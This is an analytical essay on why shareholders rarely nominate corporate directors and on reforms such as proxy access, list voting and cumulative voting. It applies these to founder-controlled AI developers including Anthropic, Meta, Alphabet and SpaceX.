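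Shareholders who disagree with a company now have to sue. They did so six times in the 2026 season, though such lawsuits had been rare for decades. A&O Shearman counts three settlements, two cases that the companies essentially won, and one that a shareholder won. New York pension funds got a proposal about workforce diversity back onto AT&T's ballot soon after suing. A small shareholder who wants an access bylaw may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

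Shareholders submitted 627 proposals in the 2026 season, 19% fewer than the year before. Social and environmental proposals each fell by about a third, but governance proposals, the category that includes proxy access, rose by about 21%. A&O Shearman suggests that shareholders moved toward subjects that companies would find harder to exclude. Shareholders can therefore still seek proxy access bylaws under the new procedure.

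Abolishing Rule 14a-8, as the SEC proposed in September, would have a much larger effect. Shareholders could still present an access proposal at a meeting where state law allowed it, but would generally have to send out their own voting materials, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). No US state currently requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

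A second part of the plan concerns proposals that a company leaves off its proxy card. At present, shareholders can stop the company from using other people's proxies to vote on such a proposal if they send their own materials to enough voters to pass it. Under the amendment, the company could vote each proxy as it liked unless the shareholder had ticked a box to prevent this. Suppose holders of 60% of the votes return only the company's card, and the box is left blank for nine-tenths of those votes. The company could then cast 54% of all votes against an access bylaw and defeat it even if everyone else supported it.

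One of the SEC's complaints is that shareholders use proposals to bargain. It points to the large number they withdraw after reaching a compromise with the company, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026). The New York funds spread proxy access largely through this kind of bargaining. The Council of Institutional Investors regards such bargaining as an advantage. Its *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8* calls proposals a "pressure-release valve" that is cheaper and less disruptive than trying to remove directors.

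The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. A similar objection helped defeat the 2010 access rule in court, so opponents of the new plan may try the same argument.

The public comment period ended on 20 November 2026. McRitchie thinks the SEC could hold a final vote before the 2027 annual meeting season, while A&O Shearman doubts that a final decision will affect that season. Investors who want a developer to adopt proxy access may therefore have one more year to propose it cheaply.

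State law could narrow the route even if the federal rule survives. Under the federal rule, anyone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years can submit a proposal, but Texas law lets SpaceX require $1 million. In the first half of 2026, shareholders approved nearly all proposals to move companies' legal homes to another state, including those at Exxon Mobil and Dell, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). Alliance Advisors expects moves to Texas to remain mostly limited to companies that have ties to the state or whose insiders own a lot of stock. Several AI developers are in the second group because their founders have large holdings.

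Investors have responded mainly by changing their own policies. In spring 2026 the Council of Institutional Investors declared the ability to submit and vote on proposals "a fundamental right" (Narita and Crowe, 2026, *Reaffirming the Fundamental Right to Shareholder Proposals and Enhancing Board Accountability*). Narita chairs the Council's board and works for the New York City comptroller, whose office led the campaign for proxy access. The Council also wants boards to review and disclose the effects when a state weakens shareholders' protections, according to Cooley's *A Number of Updated Investor Policies*.

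Companies can ignore the Council more easily than a recommendation to vote against a director. Glass Lewis may now recommend voting against the chair of a board's governance committee, or the whole committee, if the board changes the company's rules to limit shareholder proposals, according to EIN Presswire's *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. That could deter a board whose directors need other investors' votes, but a founder with most of the votes can re-elect the chair anyway.

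## Why scattered electors rarely nominate anyone

Restrictive rules explain only part of why shareholders nominate so few directors. Shareholders could run proxy contests long before companies adopted proxy access, and they almost never did. In 2011 the 3,000 largest US listed companies had 16,822 candidates for 16,797 board seats. Shareholders proposed only 26 of those candidates, according to *Improving Director Elections* (Becker and Subramanian, 2013). Nearly half of the 26 won, though shareholders presumably chose contests they had a chance of winning.

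Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means gave the classic account in 1932, describing large American companies with so many small shareholders that the managers held the power. Later writers asked why shareholders didn't combine against managers who served them badly, and found several obstacles. Shareholders may never learn enough to know that they want a different director (rational apathy). They may know, but hope that someone else will pay for the campaign (free riding). Or they may be willing to pay but fail to agree on a candidate.

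### Rational apathy

The idea comes from the study of political elections. Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action*, starts from the fact that getting information takes time and money. One vote hardly ever decides a large election, so a voter who studies the candidates gets almost nothing for the effort. In a passage from his 1957 book, quoted by the blogger DBx (2017), Downs writes that a voter benefits from a well-informed electorate whether or not he is informed himself. Each voter therefore leaves the studying to others.

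FindLaw gives the example of a shareholder who owns 0.01% of a company. If better managers would add $10 million to the company's value, her share would be $1,000. If her vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, reading both sides' materials is worth ten cents to her. She will probably throw them away, or vote with management out of habit.

When voters are uninformed, anyone who can afford to inform them also has an advantage. Downs points out that persuaders can sway undecided voters without lying, by telling them only the favourable facts. In a board election, the sitting directors can do this with the company's money.

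Apathy makes much less sense for a fund that owns $1 billion of a company's stock, because the fund has more to gain and its votes are more likely to matter. Black (1990), in *Shareholder Passivity Reexamined*, expects large investors to inform themselves as long as there are enough of them to make a difference together. But a fund that knows a company needs a new director may still not nominate one.

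### Free riding

A simple model shows why. Let *s* be the share of the benefit that an elector receives, which for a shareholder is the fraction of the company she owns. Let *G* be the total gain to all shareholders from seating a candidate, *p* the amount by which her nomination raises the candidate's chance of success, and *c* what the nomination and campaign cost her. She gains from nominating only if

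*p* × *s* × *G* > *c*

Suppose *G* is $100 million, *p* is 0.2 and *c* is $1 million. The nomination is worth an expected $20 million to the shareholders as a group, 20 times what it costs. But someone who owns 1% of the company would pay $1 million for an expected gain of $200,000. Only a shareholder with more than 5% can expect to gain more than the nomination costs. If the cost falls to $50,000, a stake of just over 0.25% is enough.

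Black uses a fuller version of this test that also subtracts the nominator's share of what the company spends on the contest. The test extends the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. Olson argued that a group is likely to get what it wants if one member would gain enough to justify paying for it alone. In a large group where nobody's contribution makes a noticeable difference, he expected no one to act unless they were compelled to or privately rewarded for contributing.

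Having a few large shareholders doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose two funds each own 6% of the company in the example. Each would gain $1.2 million from a nomination, so either could pay the $1 million and still make $200,000. But a fund makes the full $1.2 million if the other one pays. So both may wait and miss the nomination deadline. Black suggests that the largest investor may go ahead because it knows nobody else will, or that investors who own the same companies could take turns.

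If ten funds own 2% each, none can profitably act alone, but all would gain if they split the cost. Each would pay $100,000 for an expected gain of $400,000, but would do even better if the other nine paid. A smaller group that could afford to act for everyone has its own free-rider problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains, and its members may also resent those who stay out.

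Making a nomination cheaper can also make it less likely to succeed. An SEC reform called eProxy let challengers post their materials online instead of mailing them to everyone. Becker and Subramanian found that no challenger had used it by 2011, at least partly because challengers expected fewer small investors to vote.

Proxy access also reduces the cost, but its eligibility rules exclude some groups that would gain from nominating someone. The usual terms require a group of up to 20 holders to own at least 3% of the company, an average of at least 0.15% each. Twenty funds that each own 0.14% would together hold 2.8% and gain an expected $560,000 from a nomination that costs $50,000. Even if they overcame the free-rider problem and agreed on a candidate, they could not use proxy access to nominate that person.

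At a company worth $1 trillion, each of those funds would own $1.4 billion of stock. In *Designing a Shareholder Access Rule*, Bebchuk (2004) suggested that the SEC let shareholders qualify by the dollar value of their holdings as an alternative to a percentage, and gave $50 million as a possible figure. Any one of the 20 funds would qualify, with 28 times that amount.

### Failing to agree on a candidate

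Shareholders who are informed and willing to pay can still lose by splitting their votes. Suppose one board seat is open, and the holders of 60% of the votes want a safety expert in it. If their votes split evenly among an engineer, a former regulator and an academic, each expert gets 20% and management's candidate wins with 40%.

The three groups could avoid this by agreeing on one name beforehand, but each would like the other two to give way. A vote among themselves may not help. Suppose the first group prefers the engineer, then the regulator, then the academic; the second prefers the regulator, then the academic, then the engineer; and the third prefers the academic, then the engineer, then the regulator. Whichever candidate they choose, two of the three groups would prefer the same alternative.

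*Shareholder Initiative* (Gordon, 1991) uses voting theory and game theory to argue that shareholders often have good reason to give up the power to initiate action themselves, because some would use it to gain privately at the others' expense. A fund might threaten to nominate a director, then drop the threat in return for a favour. Some evidence supports this concern. According to Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, activist investors sometimes receive benefits that other shareholders don't when they settle with management. This is a good reason to make companies disclose such settlements or to ban side payments, but a weaker reason to stop shareholders from nominating directors, since a contested vote involves no such deal.

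### A warning at JPMorgan

In April 2011 an adviser to union pension funds wrote to the board of JPMorgan Chase, complaining that its three-person risk committee had no experts in banking or financial regulation. The committee's members were the head of a family investment firm who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985, the president of a natural history museum, and the chief executive of an industrial conglomerate.

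Every year, as Becker and Subramanian recount, the bank put forward 11 candidates for 11 seats, and nobody nominated an alternative. Two of the three committee members never received less than 96% of the vote. In May 2012 the bank disclosed a $2 billion trading loss, which later grew to nearly $6 billion, and its shares lost about $30 billion in value. Becker and Subramanian claim only that a risk expert would have improved the odds of spotting the problem, not that one would have prevented it.

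The pension funds had overcome rational apathy by studying the board and finding a weakness, but they owned only about 0.2% of the bank. Suppose an expert would have cut the chance of a $30 billion loss by one percentage point, which is worth $300 million, and a nomination had a 20% chance of success. The expected gain would have been $60 million for all shareholders together, but only $120,000 for the funds. A contest at a company that size would probably have cost millions.

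### Whether the law is to blame

Black blamed American law for much of what others called apathy. Investors who cooperated faced disclosure rules, the risk of lawsuits and limits on how much they could own. They could overcome any one of these obstacles, but not easily all of them at once. A fund manager who broke a rule might be personally liable, while the fund's clients would get most of the gain from a successful campaign. Black concluded that nobody had properly tried shareholder oversight.

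Haan argues in *The Pathology of Passivity* that writers before Berle and Means treated owners' absence as a fault of the system, while later writers treated passivity as a trait of small shareholders, many of whom by then were women. Companies did not always want more participation. In the 1950s AT&T reportedly turned down an offer from the broadcaster CBS to televise its annual meeting for free.

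The law has since made it easier to nominate candidates, but neither proxy access nor the universal proxy card has led to many more contests. This suggests that incentives matter more than Black and Haan allow, though watching a meeting on television takes far less effort than running a candidate, and some legal obstacles remain. For example, an investor that owns more than 5% of a company and tries to influence who is on its board must file a longer disclosure form than a passive investor.

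### What index funds do

Many large companies now have shareholders that own more than 5% of their stock. The biggest are usually managers of index funds, which buy every stock in a market index instead of picking companies. Three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together vote about a quarter of the shares in S&P 500 companies. These three are the shareholders most likely to have a large enough stake to nominate directors.

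Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, counted 3,792 director nominations at US companies between 2007 and 2018, none of them by the three managers. The managers do not seem to have made suggestions privately either. Bebchuk and Hirst found no case in the managers' own reports on their dealings with companies of one asking a company to add or remove a particular director. Each year from 2014 on, the three had more than 4,000 holdings of at least 5%. Over the full 12 years, only BlackRock filed the longer disclosure form. It did so nine times, seven of them because of its purchases of other fund managers or deals to take companies private.

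Bebchuk and Hirst explain this by separating the fund's investors from the manager who makes the decisions. Suppose a manager holds $1 billion of a company's stock and could raise the stock's value by 0.1%. The investors would gain $1 million. The manager collects a yearly fee of, say, 0.1% of the assets, so its income would rise by $1,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, that increase is worth $10,000 today, or 1% of the investors' gain. The manager normally pays for such work out of its fees, so it has no reason to spend more than $10,000.

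If the earlier model uses that 1%, a manager would need to control 500% of the company for a $1 million nomination to pay for itself. Even if the nomination cost $50,000, the manager would need to control 25%.

Competition between index funds doesn't encourage them to nominate anyone either. If one fund's nominee raises a company's share price, every rival that tracks the same index gets the same gain without spending anything. Gilson and Gordon (2013), in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism*, show that funds that pick stocks have a similar problem. In their example, a fund owns 5% of a company, and that stake makes up 3% of the fund's assets. If the fund's campaign raises the share price by 10%, its assets grow by 0.3%, and other shareholders receive 95% of the benefit. The fund might attract more customers by spending the money on advertising.

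Kahan and Rock think Bebchuk and Hirst are too pessimistic, because the biggest managers hold so much stock that even a tiny fee gives them more reason to vote carefully than most other shareholders have. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the incentive can be significant, but say it remains far below what the funds' investors would want. The two sides disagree mainly about voting, which is cheap. Neither argument shows that an index fund manager has much reason to start a costly contest.

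Index funds also tend to vote with management more than other funds do, including in contested elections, according to several studies that Bebchuk and Hirst cite. One possible reason is that fund managers sell retirement plans to the companies whose directors they vote on. They may also fear a political backlash if they use their power openly.

Institutions will oppose managers when somebody else raises an issue, but they rarely make proposals themselves. Gilson and Gordon's *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* calls such investors "rationally reticent". It reports that in 2004 and 2005 mutual funds voted almost 80% of the time for proposals to give shareholders a say over poison pills, which are defences against takeovers. Yet mutual funds submitted only 17 proposals on governance or performance between 2007 and 2009.

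A well-chosen nominee from a small shareholder can therefore win. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new hedge fund that owned about 0.02% of Exxon Mobil, nominated four directors because it thought the company was unprepared for a shift away from oil. Three of them won, with votes from all three big index fund managers. The fund's share of any rise in Exxon's value was tiny, but the victory made it famous, and the simple model leaves out this private reward. An investor that wanted a reputation for AI safety might have a similar motive.

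### When most of the benefit goes to the public

So far *G* has meant the gain to shareholders. But a safety expert on an AI developer's board might mostly benefit people who own no shares in the company. Suppose the expert would get the company to fix a dangerous system, preventing an expected $1 billion of harm, of which only $20 million would have fallen on shareholders through lawsuits and lost customers. If the nomination again costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of success, its expected benefit to society is $200 million, but a shareholder would need to own more than 25% of the company to come out ahead.

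Now suppose that fixing the system delays its launch and costs the company $300 million in profit. The shareholders as a group lose $280 million, so no stake is large enough to make the nomination pay. Concentrated ownership helps with ordinary free riding, but here it strengthens the opposition because a bigger shareholder has more reason to oppose the expert.

Some investors reply that a fund that owns the whole market cannot ignore such harm, because much of it falls on other companies it owns. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and $400 million of the $1 billion in harm would fall on listed companies other than the developer, such as banks that suffer a cyberattack. Preventing the harm saves listed companies $420 million, including the developer's $20 million, and the delay costs the developer $300 million. The fund's share of the $120 million difference is $6 million. At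 a 20% chance of success, the nomination is worth $1.2 million to the fund, slightly more than it costs.

This is the best financial argument for expecting investors to care about AI safety, and it can reverse the result for a single company. But it leaves out the other $580 million of harm, which falls on people and businesses outside the stock market. The fund also owns chip makers, data centre companies and other firms that earn more when the developer launches sooner. If the delay costs them more than $20 million in total, the nomination stops being worthwhile.

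The manager's incentives are a bigger difficulty. On Bebchuk and Hirst's assumptions, a manager that spent $1 million to produce a $1.2 million gain for its fund would receive about $12,000 of that gain. The three biggest index fund managers own a piece of nearly every listed company, so the argument fits them best, yet they nominated nobody in 12 years. Their clients may well want a safer AI industry, but the managers earn almost nothing by acting on it. A large public pension fund that runs its own investments is a better prospect, because it does not have to compete for customers.

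### Paying nominators back

If the company reimbursed a nominator, everyone who benefits would share her costs. A challenger who takes over the whole board can already ask the new directors to repay her. Open Casebook's *Shareholders* reproduces the winning side's argument for such repayment in a New York case over a contest at an aircraft company. Someone who wins a single seat has to ask directors she has just campaigned against for repayment. Bebchuk therefore wanted the SEC to arrange for successful candidates to recover some of their costs.

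Repaying only nominators whose candidates win does little for candidates who are unlikely to win. In the original example, the nominator has a 20% chance of success, so her expected cost falls from $1 million to about $800,000, and the stake she needs falls from 5% to about 4%. For a candidate with an 80% chance, the required stake falls from 1.25% to about 0.25%, so the policy mainly encourages safe choices. Also repaying nominators whose losing candidates get, say, 30% of the vote would help less familiar candidates, but shareholders would pay for more failed campaigns.

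Partial reimbursement by the company would also improve campaigns. Black notes that a shareholder with 2% of a company gets only two cents of every dollar she gains for all shareholders. She will therefore stop campaigning once another dollar of spending would gain them less than $50 in total. Cheap nomination doesn't change this, so access to the ballot may produce candidates whom nobody promotes properly. If the company paid part of the bill, she would campaign for longer.

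Reimbursement helps any nominator who can win, whatever their goal. A hedge fund that wants a quick sale of the company would benefit as much as a pension fund that wants a safety expert on the board, and shareholders who voted against either fund's candidate would help pay for the campaign.

### Bodies that nominate for many shareholders

In 1934 William O. Douglas, who later chaired the SEC, complained that the United States had no permanent organisation to look after scattered investors, and pointed out that England had a Shareholders' Protection Association (Douglas 1934). A standing nominating body could find and vet candidates for many companies at once. If it spent $500,000 on a search for AI safety experts and used the results at ten developers, the search would cost $50,000 per company.

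Black expects such savings to be greatest for questions that are much the same everywhere. Searching for qualified people partly fits that description, but someone would still have to study what each developer's board lacked. The body would also need money from investors who could benefit without paying. Olson's answer was to offer members something that nonmembers cannot have, such as private research.

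American investors have funded shared organizations before. They founded the Council of Institutional Investors in 1985, and the voting adviser ISS opened the same year. According to Black, joining such a group was legally safer than sponsoring a proposal together, because joint sponsors could become subject to joint disclosure rules. But these organizations have focused mainly on advice and lobbying.

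A standing body serves its funders. Pension funds would probably want candidates who protect the share price, while a charitable foundation could pay for a search that put public safety first. The foundation would still need a shareholder willing to submit the names.

Most listed Swedish companies have a nomination committee that works for the shareholders, not the board. Typically the company asks its three to five largest owners by votes to appoint one member each, and the board's chair often joins them. If an owner declines, the company asks the next largest. The committee proposes directors, a chair and their pay, which shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. Sweden's governance code bars executives from the committee and requires most of its members to be independent of the company.

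This arrangement deals with all three problems. Somebody has the job of studying the board, the largest owners share the work, and they must agree on one list. Taking part also costs little because the company circulates the names. However, the committee serves large owners, and small shareholders and the public have no seat on it by default. It also works best where large owners want to take part. An American version would depend on persuading index fund managers to join, and at a company whose founders hold most of the votes, the founders would largely control the committee.

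The law professors Ronald Gilson and Reinier Kraakman proposed a different solution in 1991. Institutional investors would recruit professional directors, who would make a career of serving on several boards, and help elect them to a minority of the seats at each company. Ordinary independent directors have no ties to management, but they don't depend on shareholders either. The professional directors would have a reason to please the institutions, because they would depend on them for their next position. Gilson and Kraakman revived the idea in 2009, after the government had bailed out several large companies. In 2013, Gilson and Gordon wrote that it "still attracts comment but not action".

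The free-rider problem would predict this lack of action, because no single institution would gain enough from building the corps. If the corps existed, its members would serve investors as a group, which would make them tougher on managers who waste money but not necessarily on those who take profitable risks with other people's safety. US competition law also restricts people from sitting on the boards of competing companies at the same time, so a director of one AI developer could not simply join a rival's board as well.

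### Proxy advisers and votes for fund clients

Proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis study candidates and sell voting recommendations to funds. They reduce rational apathy, since hundreds of funds can share the cost of one analysis. They can also make nominating worthwhile for investors with smaller stakes. If an adviser's support would raise a candidate's chance of winning from 20% to 40%, the stake a nominator needs in the original example falls from 5% to 2.5%.

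Proxy advisers judge candidates whom others have nominated. When a candidate has no rival, even a recommendation to vote against them may change little. In 2011, the year before JPMorgan's trading loss, Glass Lewis advised shareholders to vote against a member of the bank's risk committee, and she kept her seat with 86% of the vote.

Funds pay the advisers and mostly want advice that is cheap and easy to defend. This favours general rules over a close study of one developer's safety practices. ISS also sells governance advice to companies, so it has a second set of customers to keep happy. Still, an adviser can be useful to clients who would rather not criticise a company in public. Robert Monks, who founded ISS, described himself to a reporter as a "lightning rod" for such investors.

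Index fund managers have begun to let some clients decide how the fund votes their portion of its shares, usually by choosing from a short list of voting policies. This takes some power away from managers who may be too friendly to companies. A pension fund with billions of dollars in an index fund could benefit from this, because it has staff who can study the candidates.

When an index fund lets its investors choose a voting policy, rational apathy returns, because an ordinary saver has too little at stake to study the options. Suppose she has $50,000 in the fund, and 1.5% of it, or $750, is invested in a developer worth $1 trillion. If a better director would add $100 million to the developer's value, she would gain 7.5 cents. She will probably keep the default policy or pick one by its name, so she relies on whoever wrote the policy. She also cannot nominate anyone, because the fund still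 owns the shares.

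## Nomination where one holder controls the vote

The right to nominate a director is of little use if the candidate cannot win. Cheaper nominations can help outsiders at Microsoft or Amazon, where the votes are spread among many investors. At Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, one founder or a small group of founders has more than half the votes in ordinary director elections, so a candidate they oppose loses even if every other shareholder supports her.

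### Anthropic's founders' share

Since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic has had five classes of stock. Public investors own Class A shares, which have one vote each. Seven founders belong to a company called Founder LLC, which owns the only Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits, according to Financial Express. Libnanews reports that the share's voting weight adjusts when Anthropic issues more Class A stock, so the founders keep their majority.

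The trust elects its own directors with a separate share. Classes A and F vote together on the other three seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported in September that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and one director still to be named would fill them. If every Class A holder voted for a safety researcher for one of those seats, she would get 49.9% of the vote and the founders' candidate would win with 50.1%. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, the prospectus warns Class A buyers that they cannot swing an election "regardless of how they vote".

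The gap is wider than this because the founders also own Class A shares. After the listing, each founder's personal holding carries 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven holdings add 11.2 points. If the founders vote together, they have 61.3% of the vote, leaving 38.7% for everyone else.

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to use the Class F share, so any four founders can control it. Each founder owns only a little over 1% of Anthropic, so four people who together hold about 5% of its stock can decide who fills the three seats.

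If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, provided enough of those vote. Suppose three founders support management's candidate, three support an outsider and one abstains. If the outsider wins 55% of the Class A votes, she also gets 55% of the Class F vote and takes the seat. This rule gives outside nominators one realistic strategy, which is to find a candidate who divides the founders. A lawyer writing for Legal 500 admired the rule and was surprised that the tie-breaker defaults to the public.

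### Shares that cannot vote

Anthropic's largest corporate investors cannot help elect an outside candidate because they mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. After the listing, Amazon held 34% of the non-voting stock and Alphabet 32%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). At the offering price, their stakes were worth about $159 billion and $149 billion. Either could easily pay for a campaign, but both compete with Anthropic and sell it computing power, so limiting their votes has some advantages for independent oversight.

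Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Based on the figures above, there are about 5.6 billion non-voting shares and roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares. If the partners sold all their Class N shares this way, an investor with 1% of Class A would hold less than 0.6% of it, but the founders' 50.1% would not change.

According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no economic value and vote only on certain protections. To vote for a director, an employee needs Class A stock like anyone else.

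### After the founders leave

The founders' majority has no expiry date, but it depends on enough of them staying. A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others cause for removal. If fewer than three members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The founders' majority would therefore last almost 18 months after membership fell below three. A supermajority of the founders can also give up the share earlier, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

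Class A holders would then elect the three directors not elected by the trust. But directors' terms would be staggered from then on. If one of these three seats came up each year, Class A holders would need three annual meetings to replace all three directors.

They would still have a minority of the board. Removing the trust's seats would require 85% of all Class A shares, even after the founders' special share had ended. The founders personally own about 22% of Class A now, so if they kept that proportion after leaving the company, they could block the change without the special share.

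### What a controlled company can skip

US stock exchanges normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executive pay and board nominations to independent directors. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, can opt out of all these requirements, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

Anthropic uses the exemption only for its nominating committee, where its president, Daniela Amodei, has a seat. She also chairs the board and belongs to Founder LLC. She therefore helps choose the committee's candidates and then helps decide how 50.1% of the votes are cast.

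The founders would still hold a majority of the votes, so an independent committee would have to propose people they were willing to elect. But it could search more widely, and the founders would have to reject a good candidate themselves instead of making sure nobody suggested her.

Accounts differ on why Anthropic qualifies for the exemption. KSL, which carried a Reuters report on the filing, and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* both attribute it to the trust's power to elect most of the board. Legal 500 instead attributes it to the timing of the Class F share, which Anthropic arranged to issue just before the offering. If the trust's power is enough to qualify, Anthropic could keep an executive on the committee long after the founders' majority ends.

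### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg had 60.6% of Meta's votes and 13.4% of its stock on 1 October 2026, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). All ten shareholder proposals at Meta failed in May. These failures are weak evidence of what other investors wanted, because if Zuckerberg votes against a proposal that gets 30% of the total vote, at least 76% of the other votes were in favour.

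At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half the votes in 2025, mainly through shares with ten votes each, but neither has a majority alone. Elon Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI.

| Company | Who has the majority | Share of the vote | When an outsider could beat management's candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three of seven seats) | Seven founders | 50.1% through Class F, about 61% with their own shares | Four founders support her, or the founders deadlock |
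| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.6% | Zuckerberg supports her |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Slightly more than half | Page and Brin disagree |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | More than half | Musk supports her |

These majorities can survive even when the companies need enormous sums from investors. In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting stock, which would let it pay for AI without reducing Zuckerberg's share of the votes. A committee of directors asked Zuckerberg to agree that his extra votes would end if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his ownership. He would not support this.

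Other shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg, so some of them, including union pension funds, sued in Delaware (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). Meta has since agreed not to issue the non-voting shares before or during a trial that begins on 19 April 2027 (CNA, *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*). Investors can use a lawsuit to stop a transaction that treats them unfairly, but not to put their candidate on the board.

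### Italy's list voting

Italian law guarantees minority shareholders at least one seat on a listed company's board. A family or the state is the dominant owner of many Italian companies, so an ordinary election would usually give that owner every seat. A 2005 law extended list voting, which privatised companies already used, to the boards of all listed companies.

Shareholders begin by filing lists of candidates at least 25 days before the meeting. A company can require a minimum stake to file a list, up to a limit set by Consob, the market regulator. The limit is generally 0.5% of the shares at companies worth more than €15 billion, 1% at those worth between €1 billion and €15 billion, and 2.5% at smaller ones. Some small companies with dispersed owners can require 4.5%. Shareholders don't need to have held their shares for years.

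Each shareholder then votes for one whole list. The list with the most votes fills most of the seats, but at least one director must come from the runner-up list. The runner-up list must have no direct or indirect connection with the shareholders who filed or voted for the winning list. Without this condition, a controlling family could file two lists and take the minority's seat too.

Suppose a family has 60% of the votes at a company with nine directors, investment funds have 25%, and a rival firm has 15%. The family would choose all nine directors in an ordinary election, but under list voting it chooses eight and the funds choose one. Company bylaws can give minority shareholders more seats. At the energy companies Enel and Eni, where the Italian state is the largest shareholder, minority lists fill three of the nine seats. Minority shareholders also choose the chair of a separate board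 of auditors, which monitors whether the directors obey the law.

At a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 0.5% stake would cost $7.5 billion. The usual American proxy access terms require holding a 3% stake, worth $45 billion at this company, for three years, and guarantee only a place on the ballot.

Italian fund managers nominate candidates jointly through a managers' committee supported by their trade association, Assogestioni. The committee uses a recruitment firm to find independent candidates, agrees on a list and combines enough of its members' shareholdings to file it. Foreign funds can join. This arrangement removes much of the free-rider problem because the managers split the cost and know they will probably win a seat.

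The committee usually names fewer candidates than there are seats, because its members want to monitor companies rather than run them. Short lists also reduce the managers' legal risk. Investors who cooperate to take control of an Italian company may have to offer to buy everyone else's shares, but the regulator does not treat cooperation on a minority list as an attempt to take control.

### What minority directors have achieved

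Roughly half of Italy's listed companies have at least one minority director, and such directors are more common at large companies. Minority shareholders there therefore use their right to a board seat far more than American shareholders use proxy access. A guaranteed seat seems to give shareholders a much stronger reason to nominate someone than a guaranteed place on the ballot does.

It is harder to tell whether minority directors improve decisions. Studies have generally associated them with higher company valuations and more open disagreement on boards. But minority lists are most common where institutional investors own a lot of stock, and those investors may choose better companies or press managers in other ways. A lone director can still lose every vote, and none of this research measures whether minority directors make a company safer for the public.

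Italy changed the system in 2024, partly because some boards had begun to nominate their own successors. Under the law as enacted, an outgoing board can file a list only if two-thirds of its directors approve and the list has a third more names than there are seats. If the board's list wins, shareholders vote again on each of its candidates, and rival lists get at least a fifth of the seats. If the rival lists together won more than 20% of the vote, they get seats in proportion to their votes, but a list with under 3% gets none.

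For a board of 15, the outgoing directors must therefore name 20 candidates. If their list wins 60% of the vote and other lists win 40%, the others get six seats, when previously they might have got one. Supporters see this as a limit on self-perpetuating boards, while critics fear that boards will become divided or that companies will move abroad. The change does little for companies like Anthropic or Meta, because a controlling shareholder can file its own list and leave the minority with the smaller number of seats guaranteed under the older rules.

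### Letting public investors choose some independent directors

Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed a narrower reform in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017). They based it on the fact that even a director with no other ties to the controller depends on the controller for her seat and has no comparable reason to please other investors.

Bebchuk and Hamdani propose making some independent directors accountable to public investors, meaning shareholders other than the controller. Those investors could elect the directors, veto the controller's choices, or decide whether a director gets another term. The controller could not remove such a director alone. Israel already has a similar system, which requires public companies to have at least two external directors whom the controller normally cannot elect without support from other shareholders.

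A veto is weaker than a right to nominate. Suppose Anthropic's founders propose a retired executive for their third seat, and most outside Class A holders reject her. The founders can keep proposing retired executives, and the investors may eventually accept one who is merely tolerable. If the investors can nominate, they can propose the safety researcher they wanted. A vote on whether to renew a director's term falls between the two, because the director knows that outside investors will judge her record.

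Under this plan, the directors would mainly review decisions where the controller's interests conflict with those of other shareholders, such as a merger with another company the controller owns. The controller would keep its usual authority over business strategy. This makes the proposal easier for founders to accept but limits its value for AI safety. Releasing a dangerous model early might enrich both the founders and public investors, in which case these directors would have no conflict to review.

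A developer could broaden these directors' job to include approving exceptions to its safety rules. But the directors would still owe their seats to investors, some of whom might want the exceptions granted.

### Cumulative voting

Under cumulative voting, a shareholder gets one vote per share for each open seat and can give all of those votes to one candidate. Delaware companies can adopt the method in their charters, but few large ones have it.

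Suppose Anthropic used cumulative voting for the three ordinary seats, and there were 1,000 votes in all, 613 held by the founders and 387 by outside Class A holders. With three seats open, the founders could cast 1,839 votes and the outsiders 1,161. If the outsiders gave all their votes to one candidate, the founders would need at least 3,486 votes to put three candidates ahead of her. The founders would therefore win two seats and the outsiders one.

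Outside holders could elect their candidate with slightly more than half of the outside vote. If the founders spread their votes evenly, each of their three candidates would get 613. Outside holders with 205 of the original 1,000 votes could cast 615 for their own candidate and win.

In general, when *n* seats are being filled, a group with more than 1/(*n* + 1) of the votes cast is certain of one seat. The threshold is a quarter for three seats and about 9% for ten, so on a ten-seat board at Meta, other shareholders could elect four directors with their 39.4% of the votes.

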